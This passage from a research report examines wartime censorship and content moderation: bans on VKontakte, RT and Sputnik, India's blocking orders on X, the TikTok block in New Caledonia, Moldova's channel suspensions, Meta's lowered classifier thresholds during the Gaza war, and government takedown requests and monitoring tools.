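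At least 90 per cent of the users on the Ukrainian side were still logging in a month or more after the ban, most likely through VPNs, but they posted much less. Posting fell as much among pro-Russian users as among pro-Ukrainian ones, Golovchenko wrote on The Journal of Politics blog (2021), and he concluded that inconvenience mattered more than politics. Starting a VPN adds only a few seconds to a login, but that was enough to deter people who had political reasons to resist the ban. He expects other bans to reduce posting in this way only if they actually slow the connection, people have a similar service to switch to, and the public already knows the banned service.

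Golovchenko's comparison of Ukrainian VKontakte users with Crimeans probably understates the ban's effect. Crimeans had friends north of the border, and if those friends stopped posting, Crimeans had less reason to post too. A more important limitation is that the study measures posting rather than reading. Someone who logs in to read but no longer posts still sees whatever propaganda the network carries and still gives data to a Russian company. The results therefore show that the ban disrupted conversation on VKontakte, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it achieved the government's aims.

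*The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, a study by Dek, Kononova and Marchenko for NATO's strategic communications centre, examined more than 300,000 Ukrainian profiles. After the ban, the number of active users fell by about two-thirds, and daily posts fell from 101,000 to 38,000. The users who stayed had become more closely connected, more radical and more anti-Ukrainian, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine's ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019).

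The ban could have produced this result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a network has 1,000 active users, of whom 100 hold extreme views, and after a ban 240 of the moderates and 60 of the extremists remain. The extreme share has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, although the network has 40 fewer extremists and far fewer moderates for them to influence. This explanation requires committed users to leave more slowly than others, which appears to conflict with Golovchenko's finding, but the two studies covered different users over different periods, so both may be right.

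Ukraine has been more cautious about restricting Telegram, which many Ukrainians now use for news. In September 2024 its National Cybersecurity Coordination Centre barred the app from the work devices of officials, soldiers and staff at critical infrastructure, except where their duties required it. The Centre cited the risk of Russian spying and did not restrict public use. Audience figures cannot show whether the rule worked, because its purpose was to keep secrets from Russia.

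### The legal basis for banning RT and Sputnik

The European Union suspended two Russian state outlets, RT (formerly Russia Today) and Sputnik, on 2 March 2022, six days after the invasion of Ukraine began. The ban covered television, satellite, internet providers and social media. The Council, which represents the member governments, used its sanctions powers, much as Ukraine had done in 2017. It called the outlets "essential and instrumental" in supporting the aggression.

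The European Federation of Journalists criticised the EU's ban on Russian state media, calling it a mistake to fight disinformation with censorship. Voorhoof (2022), in *EU silences Russian state media*, added that the ban affected reporting by European outlets. In the strongest legal defence, a writer on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2022) argued that the EU could justify the ban as a measure against "propaganda for war", which international law prohibits, but should not base it on the outlets' record of disinformation.

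RT's French company sued over the ban, but on 27 July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld it as a proportionate restriction on free expression, citing the prohibition of war propaganda. The studies described below had not yet appeared, so the judges had to assess proportionality without measurements of what the ban had achieved.

The ban's first term ran until 31 July 2022. The Council has since renewed it into 2026 along with its other economic sanctions, normally for six months at a time. It has also added to the list of sanctioned media entities, which reached 26 by June 2025, according to *Holding the line* (2025), an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation.

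### How much of their audience the outlets lost

An earlier ISD study, *Effectiveness of the sanctions on Russian state-affiliated media in the European Union* (Balint, Wildon et al., 2022), used commercial estimates of traffic to 69 news sites belonging to RT and Sputnik's parent company. Visits from EU countries fell by 74 per cent, from an average of 54 million a month in the summer of 2021 to 14 million in June 2022. Worldwide, visits fell by only 18 per cent.

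The figures for individual countries are less reliable. Six countries, including Sweden and Belgium, appear to have sent no visitors at all in June 2022, while traffic from Estonia rose by 953 per cent and from the Netherlands by 461 per cent. The traffic service listed only the five countries that sent each site the most visitors, so a country that dropped to sixth place would appear to send none, and one that rose to fifth would appear to have sent none before. VPNs also distort the count, because a reader in Berlin whose VPN runs through Zurich counts as Swiss.

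*Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent, 2026) provides a more careful test, using 677,780 tweets about the war from 146,633 users in seven countries between 22 February and 15 March 2022. Five were EU countries, and the other two, Britain and Switzerland, had not yet blocked the outlets on Twitter.

The study compared three differences at once: between the periods before and after the ban, between EU and non-EU users, and between users connected to RT or Sputnik and everyone else. Connected users had interacted with the outlets or with someone who had. Suppose pro-Russian posts fell by 30 per cent among connected EU users, by 10 per cent among unconnected EU users, and by 5 per cent in both groups outside the EU. The study would attribute the 20-point gap inside the EU to the ban, because no such gap opened outside it.

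After the ban, connected EU users posted 21.7 per cent less pro-Russian material than they otherwise would have. A simpler comparison of all EU users with all non-EU users showed a 13.6 per cent fall. Users who had posted pro-Russian material on at least half of the days before the ban did not fill the gap, and their own output fell by 14.5 per cent. Caesmann and colleagues think the two outlets had supplied ready-made stories and set the day's agenda for others. The share of EU users' tweets on the outlets' five main topics of the day fell by 17 per cent after the ban.

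The 13.6 per cent figure depends on the stronger assumption, because the arrival of refugees and growing anger at Russia may have discouraged pro-Russian posts in the EU even without a ban. Mentions of RT and Sputnik also rose by about a third in the comparison countries, and if the outlets shifted their efforts there, the difference between the two groups would overstate the fall in the EU. The study covers only two weeks, partly because Britain imposed its own ban on 18 March and partly because Twitter later withdrew researchers' free access to its data.

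An earlier version of the paper, *Censorship in Democracy* (Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues, 2024), reported that the effect had vanished within two weeks and that other suppliers had replaced the banned outlets. By September 2025, Caesmann and colleagues estimated that daily pro-Russian tweets per active user had dropped by 10.9 per cent. All three versions examine the same ban on the same platform, but the conclusions about substitution reversed between drafts, so the direction of the effect on connected users is safer to rely on than its size or duration.

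Caesmann and colleagues had a large language model, GPT-4o-mini, label each tweet as pro-Russian, neutral or anti-Russian. They checked the labels against a measure of how similar the tweets were to those of Russian and Ukrainian government accounts, and the two methods agreed closely. This is a documented use of AI to measure censorship. A government could similarly have a model label live posts to monitor political opinion automatically, but that is a projection.

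### Mirrors, reposts and Telegram

Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024), in *Blocking the information war?*, counted the links posted in 492 public Facebook groups in the three months before and after the EU banned RT and Sputnik. The groups were in nine Western European countries and regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy sites. Links to RT and Sputnik fell sharply, while links to other pro-Russian outlets hardly changed.

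The groups also shared many links to Telegram channels. Among the 50 they shared most, the number carrying pro-Russian claims about the war rose from 7 to 14. The study has no comparison group outside the EU, and the war had just begun, so such channels might have gained readers anyway. Telegram had blocked the RT and Sputnik channels for European users, but this did not stop other channels from making the same claims.

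YouTube went further than EU law required and removed Russian state channels worldwide on 11 March 2022. *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) uses 12.3 million comments collected from 40 Russian-language channels. Daily comments fell from 12,517 to 23 on the banned channels and rose from 1,199 to 2,513 on pro-Kremlin channels that YouTube had left up.

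The increase in comments on the surviving channels replaced only about a tenth of the comments lost. Some of that increase may not be substitution, because the baseline comes from before the invasion, when there was less to argue about. But the jump came abruptly at the time of the ban, and people who had commented on the banned channels more than doubled their activity on the surviving ones, perhaps because YouTube recommended those channels. Comments are also a poor measure of viewing, since most viewers don't comment.

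The outlets found ways around the EU ban as well. Balint and colleagues found new RT addresses with identical content, copies they could not trace to RT, and other sites that pasted in whole articles or linked to them. The new addresses drew millions of visits a month, and on average 86 per cent of these came from the EU. Chatbots that quote sanctioned outlets are a newer way around the ban.

Many providers never blocked the original sites. Providers usually block a site through the domain name system, which translates a web address into the number a computer needs to find the site. To block RT, a provider stops its own server from translating the address. Phones and browsers set to use Google's or Cloudflare's servers still get the number, sometimes without their owners having chosen that setting.

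In 2025 ISD tried 58 sanctioned web addresses through the three largest internet providers in each of six EU countries. The providers blocked 247 of 1,044 attempts, fewer than a quarter. Slovakia's providers blocked none, and the authorities' legal power to order such blocks had expired at the end of September 2022. *Internet sanctions on Russian media*, a report from the censorship-measurement project OONI, also found that blocking varied widely within single countries.

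Sanctioned sites did not consistently draw fewer visitors in countries where providers blocked more. German providers blocked more than those of any other country in the test, yet five sanctioned sites still drew over 50,000 visitors a month from Germany. Two of Italy's three providers blocked nothing, and no site drew more than 30,000 Italians. RT publishes in German but not in Italian, which may explain more of the difference than the blocking does. In May 2025, about 2,450 accounts on X posted some 49,100 links to banned sites, but that count is worldwide and includes many posts in languages that suggest readers outside Europe.

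### India's secret list

In May 2025, during several days of fighting with Pakistan, the Indian government ordered X to block more than 8,000 accounts in India. X complied under protest. It said that in most cases the orders did not identify which posts had broken the law, DW reported. The government also told streaming services to remove all films, songs and podcasts from Pakistan. People who disobey a blocking order face up to seven years in prison, according to JURIST's *Press freedom group urges transparency*.

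X's statement is the main public source for the size of the order. Within a day, X had blocked Indian users from seeing the account that published it, citing a legal demand, according to Storyboard18's *X's Global Affairs account withheld in India* (2025).

X withheld the accounts only inside India, so people elsewhere could still read them. In principle, a researcher could use this as a natural experiment and compare how Indian and foreign users discussed the fighting before and after the order, as Caesmann and colleagues compared Germans with Britons. But the researcher would need the names of the accounts and the dates they were blocked, and the government has published neither. India's blocking rules keep such orders confidential. X called for their release, apparently without success.

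Secrecy also hides mistakes. Some weeks after the May directive, X blocked the news agency Reuters in India, along with the Turkish broadcaster TRT World and China's *Global Times*. The government denied having issued any new order. It said the blocks were an unintended, delayed result of the directive and blamed X for taking 21 hours to restore access, according to CPJ's *X accuses India of press censorship after it blocks news outlets' accounts*. If that is true, Reuters had been on a wartime blocking list for weeks without the public knowing. Nobody outside the government and X can say how many of the other accounts belonged to journalists and how many to people spreading the false claims the government said it was fighting.

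### TikTok in New Caledonia

France blocked TikTok in New Caledonia, its Pacific territory, from 15 to 29 May 2024. Riots had broken out over a plan to change who could vote in local elections, and several people had died, but the territory was not at war. It has one telecom operator, which made the block easy to carry out.

The French government told the court that blocking TikTok in New Caledonia had helped to quell the violence, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The violence eased within days, but the state of emergency began on the same day as the block, so the timing cannot separate their effects. RTÉ's *Why did France ban TikTok in Pacific New Caledonia?* judged that the ban's contribution was impossible to assess.

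VPN figures are a poor measure of a block's effect. TechRadar's *French Tiktok ban makes VPN usage soar in New Caledonia* (2024) says one provider reported a 150 per cent rise in sign-ups and another, Proton, reported an increase of 2,500 per cent above normal. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, which may have been tiny in a territory of about 270,000 people. The VKontakte results also suggest that people who get round a block may still use the service less.

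The French government had a weak case for choosing TikTok as the platform to block in New Caledonia. Officials blamed foreign interference, but Islands Business (2025) reported that Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign influence online, had detected the campaign on X and Facebook. In court, officials said they chose TikTok because the rioters fit the profile of its users. La Quadrature du Net's *TikTok censorship in New Caledonia* reports that the examples they produced were videos denouncing police violence and civilian militias, and that none called for violence. La Quadrature du Net was one of the applicants in the case, and its account is openly partisan.

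On 23 May a judge refused to suspend the block, partly because it was due to end soon. Almost a year later, on 1 April 2025, the full case reached a decision and France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, annulled the block. It accepted that the riots were exceptional and that TikTok's algorithms had spread incitement very fast. It also accepted that a prime minister may interrupt a platform in such circumstances for reasons no statute provides for, as long as three conditions hold:

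- The block must be indispensable to deal with the events.
- No less restrictive technical measure can be available straight away.
- The block can last only as long as officials need to find and apply such a measure, for instance by disabling some of the platform's functions.

The government failed the condition on duration because it had tied the block to the continuing disorder, with no fixed end and no duty to look for alternatives. The judges did not ask for proof that the block had reduced violence, and the conditions do not require a government to collect any.

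The applicants won, with 3,000 euros in costs for each case, but under the ruling a future prime minister who announces a short block and a search for alternatives would have a good chance of winning. The ruling relies on a doctrine of "exceptional circumstances" that the court developed during the First World War. A commentator on Verfassungsblog (2025) thought the ruling could fundamentally reshape emergency powers in France.

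### Moldova's television channels

Moldova declared a state of emergency on the day Russia invaded neighbouring Ukraine. On 16 December 2022 its Commission for Emergency Situations, chaired by the prime minister, suspended the licences of six channels that mainly retransmitted Russian programmes, saying that their coverage of national events and the war was biased and manipulative. Moldova's ombudsman objected that only a court should decide such suspensions, according to IPN's *Ombudsman seeks revision of CES decision to suspend licenses*. *Six Moldovan TV channels suspended* (Richter, 2023) notes that the order left the channels' websites running. The authorities blocked dozens of other sites during the emergency.

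On 30 October 2023, six days before local elections, Moldova's Commission for Emergency Situations suspended six more channels. It relied on an intelligence service report that Russia was trying to influence the vote, according to Moldpres' *Moldova's Commission for Emergency Situations instructs measures on country's information security*. The report may well have been right, but the government was itself facing an election when it took the channels off the air.

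The suspensions continued after the emergency ended on schedule at the end of December 2023. On 29 December a different body, the Council for the Promotion of Investment Projects of National Importance, suspended six of the stations until they supplied information about their investments, as CJI's *We condemn the new mechanism for the suspension of TV licenses*, a protest by Moldovan media organisations, recorded. The government's spokesman said all twelve would stay off the air until it was clear who really owned them, according to IPN's *12 TV channels remain with license suspended*.

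The legal reason had changed from what the channels broadcast to who paid for them. In March 2024 the investment council suspended the broadcaster Canal 5, which the emergency commission had never acted against. In May it withdrew the licences of three companies, which ran five of the original twelve channels, because each had disclosed only one of its several bank accounts. The Government of Moldova's *Three companies left without broadcasting licences due to dubious funding* (2024) linked the companies to Vladimir Plahotniuc and Ilan Shor, two fugitive businessmen. A regulator can legitimately investigate hidden ownership with or without an emergency. But a viewer in Chișinău would have noticed no difference between December and January, even though the emergency power had formally ended.

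These decisions record licences, dates and reasons, but not what viewers turned to instead, which might have been another Moldovan channel, satellite television or Telegram.

### What access figures cannot show

Access figures do not show who stopped watching. Research on China's blocking of Wikipedia, cited by Santos Okholm and colleagues, found that the block affected occasional readers most and that frequent readers kept seeking out the banned pages. If RT mainly persuaded people who came across it by chance, a ban that left only its devoted audience could prevent more persuasion than the traffic figures suggest, but the same drop in visits would have changed very little if those people ignored what they read.

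Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier work finding that Russian state media contributed to polarisation in Ukrainian parliamentary elections, which gives some reason to think that less exposure could mean less influence. However, that work did not measure the effects of these bans, and people who already believe a story may keep believing it after the source disappears.

Censorship may also change what people believe about the censor. In 2025 Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy and told a random half of them about the ban on RT and Sputnik. That half rated the EU's commitment to free speech and independent media slightly lower, by 0.09 of a standard deviation, a difference that only just passed a lenient statistical test. The drop came mainly among people who placed themselves in the political centre, although the researchers had not planned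 that comparison. An experiment cited by Santos Okholm and colleagues found that censorship lowered trust in the government and made the banned information more credible.

None of this measures whether Europeans came to believe less Russian propaganda about Ukraine. A direct test would ask the same people the same questions before and after a ban, both inside and outside the area it covers. Governments rarely announce wartime bans early enough for researchers to start such a survey, so it would have to be running already. Security effects are even harder to isolate because a government that blocks a channel in an emergency usually also deploys police, arrests suspects and imposes other restrictions in the same week.

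## Automated moderation and monitoring as deployed in wartime

Bans on RT or VKontakte are public and researchers can date them, but software can hide or remove individual posts without any announcement. In the Gaza war that began in October 2023, much of that software belonged to Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram. A company enforcing its own rules is not a state controlling information, but in recent wars governments have asked companies to remove posts, threatened them with fines, and bought software to do the monitoring themselves.

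### How a hiding threshold works

Meta runs a classifier on Instagram comments that scores how likely each one is to be hostile, and hides those that reach a threshold. Suppose five comments score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent. Meta would hide one of them at a threshold of 80 per cent, three at 40 per cent and four at 25 per cent. It can change the threshold without changing the classifier or showing users a new rule. If the scores are accurate, a threshold of 40 per cent hides some comments that are probably harmless, such as those scoring 45 per cent.

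After the Hamas attack of 7 October, comments from Israel, Lebanon and the Palestinian territories rose five- to tenfold, and Meta lowered its threshold for filtering them from 80 to 40 per cent, according to Ynet's *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, 2023) reports that hateful comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, so Meta tightened the filter again, but only there. *The Wall Street Journal*, which published the article, put the new threshold at 25 per cent. Muslim employees objected on an internal forum.

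Meta also had a hostile-speech classifier for Hebrew but was not using it on Instagram comments because the company had too little data for the classifier to work properly, according to a *Journal* passage quoted by The Intercept (2023). The strictest setting therefore applied to Palestinian comments while no such classifier was scoring Hebrew ones.

Meta also made its software quicker to remove violent and graphic posts from Israel and Gaza, in every language, according to *Al-Shifa Hospital*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation. BNN Bloomberg reported that Meta lowered the threshold at which Facebook and Instagram stop recommending a post. Meta has confirmed that it adjusted its thresholds, but the exact percentages come from the press.

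Meta gave its reasons in a letter to United Nations experts (Sissons, 2024, *Meta replies to UN Working Group on business & human rights letter*). It said it wanted to avoid amplifying violent and hateful posts, which had surged along with legitimate ones, when the risk of violence was high. It admitted that such measures can inadvertently limit harmless or even helpful posts, and said it tried to keep them proportionate and temporary. It also relaxed some spam limits so that heavy users would not lose access, and removed the most graphic posts without penalizing the accounts that shared them.

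Meta had reasonable grounds for acting quickly, because it had too few people to review everything and Hamas had used social media to broadcast its killings. But Meta was under pressure from the European Union, which rebuked it over Hamas content that October and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its annual revenue. Meta announced that it had acted on 795,000 posts. No published evidence shows how much the threat of a fine influenced its thresholds for automated moderation.

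### What the 2022 review had found

Meta had reason to expect that lower thresholds would affect Arabic speakers most. After fighting in May 2021, the Oversight Board asked for an independent check for bias, and Meta hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which published its findings in September 2022. It found that Meta's systems had automatically flagged Arabic content at a "significantly higher" rate than Hebrew content, even allowing for the number of speakers, according to *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, an August 2024 *Guardian* article. The consultancy attributed this partly to Meta having a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but none for Hebrew, and called any bias unintentional.

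The reviewers concluded that Meta's policies may have caused more mistaken removals of Arabic posts. A higher rate of flagging alone would not show this, because more Arabic posts could have broken the rules. Meta's rules contribute to the problem because they forbid praise of organisations the company lists as dangerous. Meta draws heavily on American terrorism lists, which include Palestinian political movements with armed wings.

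The consultancy made 21 recommendations. By June 2025 Meta had carried out 16, was still working on one and had decided not to act on four, according to its final progress report, Meta (2025). Meta launched a Hebrew classifier, and since November 2024 it has sent Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand the dialect. It declined to give users a more precise reason for each penalty, citing higher priorities. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 complained in *Israel and Palestine* that two years after the review Meta was still over-moderating posts about Palestine while inflammatory Hebrew posts were rampant. The *Guardian* article adds that Meta checked how accurately it moderated Arabic but had no equivalent check for Hebrew, so the company could not have fully compared the two.

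### Two videos and an automatic appeal

In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video apparently filmed at or close to Al-Shifa hospital in Gaza City just after a strike. It showed injured and lifeless people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack. Without any human review, Meta's software removed the post as too graphic, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifier indicated "a high confidence level" that the post broke the rules.

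Meta restored the video behind a warning screen only after the Oversight Board took up the case. The company could not tell whether the video showed internal organs, which the rule prohibited, but said that even if it did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. In December the Board overturned the original removal in its first expedited ruling, alongside a second case about a video of hostages taken from Israel. It accepted the warning screens in both cases but objected that Meta had also stopped recommending the videos.

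The Board suggested that the lowered threshold may have made matters worse. That is possible, but a post that the classifier scored with high confidence might have been removed under the old threshold too. Restoring that threshold would not have fixed two more basic problems. The software could detect a bloody scene but did not allow for a caption condemning it, and it apparently could not choose a warning screen instead of deletion.

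Meta also used matching software, which removes every copy of a video once staff have judged one copy to break the rules. This saves moderators from watching the same killing thousands of times, but one mistaken decision removes every copy. Meta suspended penalties for removals of this kind.

### Did Meta restore the settings?

Meta told the Board that the changes were temporary. By 11 December 2023, nine weeks after the attack, it had not returned the thresholds to their earlier levels. It then said it would give no further updates on the case because the Board had made no recommendations, PBS reported.

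Its later progress reports, Meta (2024) and the final one of December 2025, do not mention the thresholds. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised to "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted by Kayyali (2025) in *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. He did not mention the wartime settings, but this general change may have replaced them without anyone formally ending them. Meta has also marked as complete a recommendation that it explain how it sets thresholds, but the recommendation covered only the process, not the numbers.

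Meta has not publicly confirmed whether its October 2023 settings are still in force or have been reversed. A threshold is the easiest wartime measure for a state or company to reverse, but it is one of the hardest for outsiders to check.

### What 3,520 complaints can show

The largest collection of cases comes from 7amleh, a Palestinian digital-rights group that campaigns against Meta's policies and is also one of the company's official partners for reporting problems. In *The Platformicide of Palestine*, Cristiano (2026) analysed 3,520 complaints that users submitted to the group between January 2021 and December 2025. The researchers could identify the rule Meta had applied in only about a third of the complaints, and 57 per cent of those fell under the policy on dangerous organisations. The most common penalty was account suspension, which harms a journalist far more than losing one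 post. Meta did not answer nearly half of 7amleh's 2,828 appeals.

The report argues that the emergency thresholds increased wrongful moderation. Meta acknowledged wrongly removing content in 14 cases before 7 October 2023 and 248 afterwards, a rise from 0.8 to 23 per cent. But the share of cases in which Meta restored the content or account rose much less, from 24 to 30 per cent. Some of the jump in admitted errors may therefore reflect franker replies, not more errors. (The report elsewhere gives restoration rates of 2.2 and 44.2 per cent, but those rest on 347 cases, far fewer than its own total of 926.)

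The monthly rate of complaints barely changed either. The group logged 1,938 in the 33 months before the attack and 1,582 in the 26 months after it, about 60 a month in both periods. If wrongful removals had risen sharply, one would expect more complaints, unless people had given up complaining or the group could not process any more. Cases under the rule on graphic violence rose from 24 to 37, which fits the lowered threshold, but the numbers are small.

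Human Rights Watch collected cases in October and November 2023 by asking the public, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of online censorship of any viewpoint. Of the 1,050 cases it accepted for *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestinians. The organisation warned that this split might not match the overall pattern, since people who lost pro-Israeli posts may have been less inclined to write to it. More than 300 people had been unable to appeal.

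Both collections show that Meta removed many lawful posts about the war, and the company has admitted hundreds of mistakes. The collections cannot show how often this happened, because nobody outside Meta knows how many posts its software handled correctly.

### Requests from Israel's Cyber Unit

Israel's State Attorney's Office set up a Cyber Unit in September 2015. Security agencies send the unit posts they want removed, and it passes them on to the platforms. If the unit claims that a post breaks Israeli law, Meta may hide the post in Israel, notify the person who posted it and count the case in a public report. If the unit claims instead that the post breaks Meta's own rules, Meta can delete the post everywhere, and no public report includes the case.

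The figures below come from Fortune's *Why Facebook and Google Are Complying With Israel to Delete Certain Content* (2016), Calcalist's *Who gets to define incitement?*, the page *Cyber unit reports 800% increase in online terror incitement amid recent attacks* by the campaign group Christians United for Israel, Gribanova's *The Hidden Risks of Platform Control Over Historical Memory* (2025), and The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026).

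| Period | Volume or compliance | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Up to 95% granted, from 50% a year earlier | Israel's justice minister |
| First ten days of fighting, May 2021 | Over 1,500 requests, a 700% increase | The unit |
| Weeks after an attack in March 2022 | 5,815 posts referred to the unit by security officials | The unit |
| Roughly the first month of the Gaza war | 9,500 requests to leading platforms | Cited by Gribanova |
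| 2023 | 92% granted | State Attorney's Office |
| Since 7 October 2023 | 94% granted by Meta | Leaked Meta data |

The 94 per cent figure comes from Drop Site News, which obtained internal Meta data and reported that Israel asks for far more removals than any other government. Most governments concentrate on their own citizens' posts, but Israel's requests have covered posts by users in many countries. Drop Site News also alleges that Meta responded by removing more posts automatically, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from Meta's published figures.

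One innocent explanation for a high compliance rate is that the unit picks posts that plainly break the rules. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, favours another, that the requests get little scrutiny. The Intercept found that requests about the Iran war repeated, word for word, language about the Hamas attack from requests about Gaza. Douek said this suggests officials "don't expect their requests are being reviewed very carefully". The repetition is suggestive but not conclusive, because offices that send thousands of notices commonly use standard wording.

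The Iran requests covered posts mourning Ayatollah Khamenei, posts supporting Iran's missile attacks and pictures of missile impacts. Some requests had little to do with the fighting, such as those covering angry posts about a minister's visit to the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Meta granted some of the requests. A source told The Intercept that Israel also wanted a general ban on images of war damage on its territory, which would have extended the military censor's restrictions to users worldwide, but that Meta had so far refused. Meta replied that anyone can report a post and that it judges every report by its own policies.

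Two rights groups asked Israel's Supreme Court to stop the voluntary requests in *Adalah v. State Attorney's Office*, and lost in 2021. The judges reasoned that the platform, not the state, decides whether to remove a post, according to a later ruling published by the law firm Afik & Co. (2026). The majority also regarded the unit as dealing with the platform rather than with the user whose post is removed, though Justice Hayut disagreed. "Voluntary" needs some qualification, because compliance rose to 95 per cent in 2016 after a minister threatened to expose companies to prosecution.

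Meta has promised since 2022 to publish how many posts it removes under its own rules at governments' request. In December 2025 it said it was still building the systems to count them.

### Monitoring tools that governments run themselves

In the table, "confirmed" means that official documents or statements describe the use, "reported" means that journalists describe it, and "alleged" means that the claim comes from a campaigner or a seller.

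| State body | Tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Customs and Border Protection | Babel X, which searches and translates social media posts | Confirmed |
| US State Department | AI review of student visa holders' accounts | Reported |
| Britain's counter-disinformation unit | Reports from Logically, a company that uses AI | Confirmed |
| Israeli army | Morpheus, which scans soldiers' public posts | Reported |
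| Israeli police | Wider surveillance of social media; no AI tool documented | Alleged |
| Ukrainian state bodies | Osavul, which tracks propaganda campaigns | Alleged, by its maker |

In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to find foreign students who appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. The United States was not then a party to the Gaza war. At a trial in Boston that July, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had worked through about 5,000 names, most taken from a private group's website that lists pro-Palestinian activists. In September the judge ruled that the policy of deporting people over such speech violated the First Amendment. The testimony does not rule out the use of AI at another stage, but the only selection process that a court examined relied on that list.

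Britain's unit, now called the National Security Online Information Team, watched public posts about the pandemic and then about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and referred some to the platforms. The campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained files showing that the unit's reports included criticism of pandemic policy by politicians and journalists. The government said the unit studied trends and did not track individuals.

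Israeli police said they had arrested or questioned at least 170 Palestinians over online posts by 17 October 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. The legal group Adalah says the law against consuming terrorist publications, passed in November 2023, greatly increases state surveillance of social media. All Israel News reports that the army set up its own counter-incitement unit and filed 303 indictments in 2024, compared with 60 to 70 in a normal year (*IDF counter-incitement unit filed 303 indictments in 2024 for online incitement*). Neither the account of the arrests nor that of the indictments mentions AI, and people searching by hand could have found that many cases.

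Osavul is a Ukrainian company whose customers include Ukrainian state bodies. Its software is meant to find coordinated Russian campaigns, not to watch Ukrainians, but it can only find those campaigns by reading the same networks that Ukrainians use.

### Article 36 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, includes an emergency power that lawmakers added after Russia invaded Ukraine. Article 36 defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends action, the European Commission can require the largest platforms and search engines to assess whether their services add to the threat and to counter it, for example by changing their moderation or recommendation systems. The companies choose the specific steps. The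 measures last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them.

According to Gribanova, the Commission had not used the power by November 2025. She considers the definition so vague that governments could declare a crisis to suppress inconvenient views, and proposes that an independent expert group rule on each declaration within 48 hours. The board's role offers some protection against such misuse, though its members are regulators rather than judges.

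In October 2023 the EU put pressure on Meta without declaring a crisis, using only the Digital Services Act's ordinary duties and the threat of a fine. The Act's crisis power, Article 36, at least requires a formal decision with an end date. Letters from officials require neither, so the unused power may matter less than the informal pressure that already works.

### Lost evidence of war crimes

International Criminal Court prosecutors and United Nations investigators use videos that witnesses post online. Rules against graphic violence also apply to these videos, because a recording of a war crime usually shows wounded or dead people. When a classifier removes such a video within minutes, investigators may never learn that it existed.

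Gribanova writes that platforms removed millions of records of violence in the autumn of 2023, but gives no source for the number and no breakdown of what the posts contained. 7amleh also says that automated systems and government requests removed documentation of human rights violations. Human Rights Watch published a better measure of loss in 2020, finding that about 11 per cent of the social media items cited in its own reports had disappeared. That figure may include posts that users deleted themselves, and it excludes videos that vanished before anyone cited them.

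Gribanova accepts that most footage would never meet a criminal court's standards. Investigators have to establish who filmed a video, where and when, and whether anyone altered it, so a copy saved from someone's phone is a poor substitute for the original upload and its data.

Meta said in 2024 that it had finished building a way for international courts and investigators to ask it to keep relevant data for longer. This helps only when an investigator already knows about a post, since Meta may permanently delete posts that nobody has asked about. Gribanova proposes a secure archive where platforms would have to store anything they remove that may show an international crime. Accredited courts could open the archive, but the governments that had requested the removals could not. The archive would need strong security because it would hold recordings of people's deaths and the identities of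 witnesses.

### What outside audits cannot see

To check whether Meta treats Arabic and Hebrew alike, an auditor would need a random sample of posts in both languages, including those Meta left up, with each post's score and the threshold that applied that day. Outside groups have only the posts that people complained about, and those records are often incomplete. Only 620 of 7amleh's 3,520 cases included a screenshot of the user's post.

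Reduced visibility is even harder to document. Meta usually notifies people when it deletes their posts, but someone whose posts stop appearing in other people's recommendations sees only a smaller audience, which could have many causes. 7amleh recorded 2 such cases before October 2023 and 56 afterwards, though some of the increase may come from people having learned to suspect reduced visibility.

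Some rules are not public either. The Oversight Board disclosed that from February 2025 Meta had enforced an unpublished policy on how users could share statements by Syria's president, so outsiders could not have checked its removals against the policy. Informal channels leave even less of a record. Organisers of Iron Truth, an Israeli volunteer project, collected reports of objectionable posts from nearly 2,000 people and passed them to sympathetic employees at technology companies, according to chat logs seen by The Intercept (2024). Some of the posts were racist or false, and others merely criticised Israel. An auditor would be unable to distinguish a removal arranged this way from any other.

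Complaint counts also depend on whether people report violations. 7amleh logged 307 violations across all platforms in May 2026 and 114 in June. In its *Quarterly Report* (2026), the group warned that a decrease might reflect changes in what users reported rather than improvement by the platforms.

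## Tests of what language models can read, flag and withhold

Outsiders cannot inspect Meta's classifiers, but they can give text to any commercial or open language model and count its mistakes. No public collection of wartime leaks seems to exist, so the closest available tests use hate speech, diplomatic cables, coded talk about drugs, and government records that officials have to redact.

### Hate speech on an ordinary day

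Recall is the share of real cases that a program catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. A program that flags everything has perfect recall, but its precision is low if real cases are rare.

For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues sampled 540,000 tweets across eight languages and four countries from the 375 million posted publicly on one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet, and about 0.29 per cent were hateful. The team then tested widely used classifiers and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that received a written definition of hate speech but no labelled examples.

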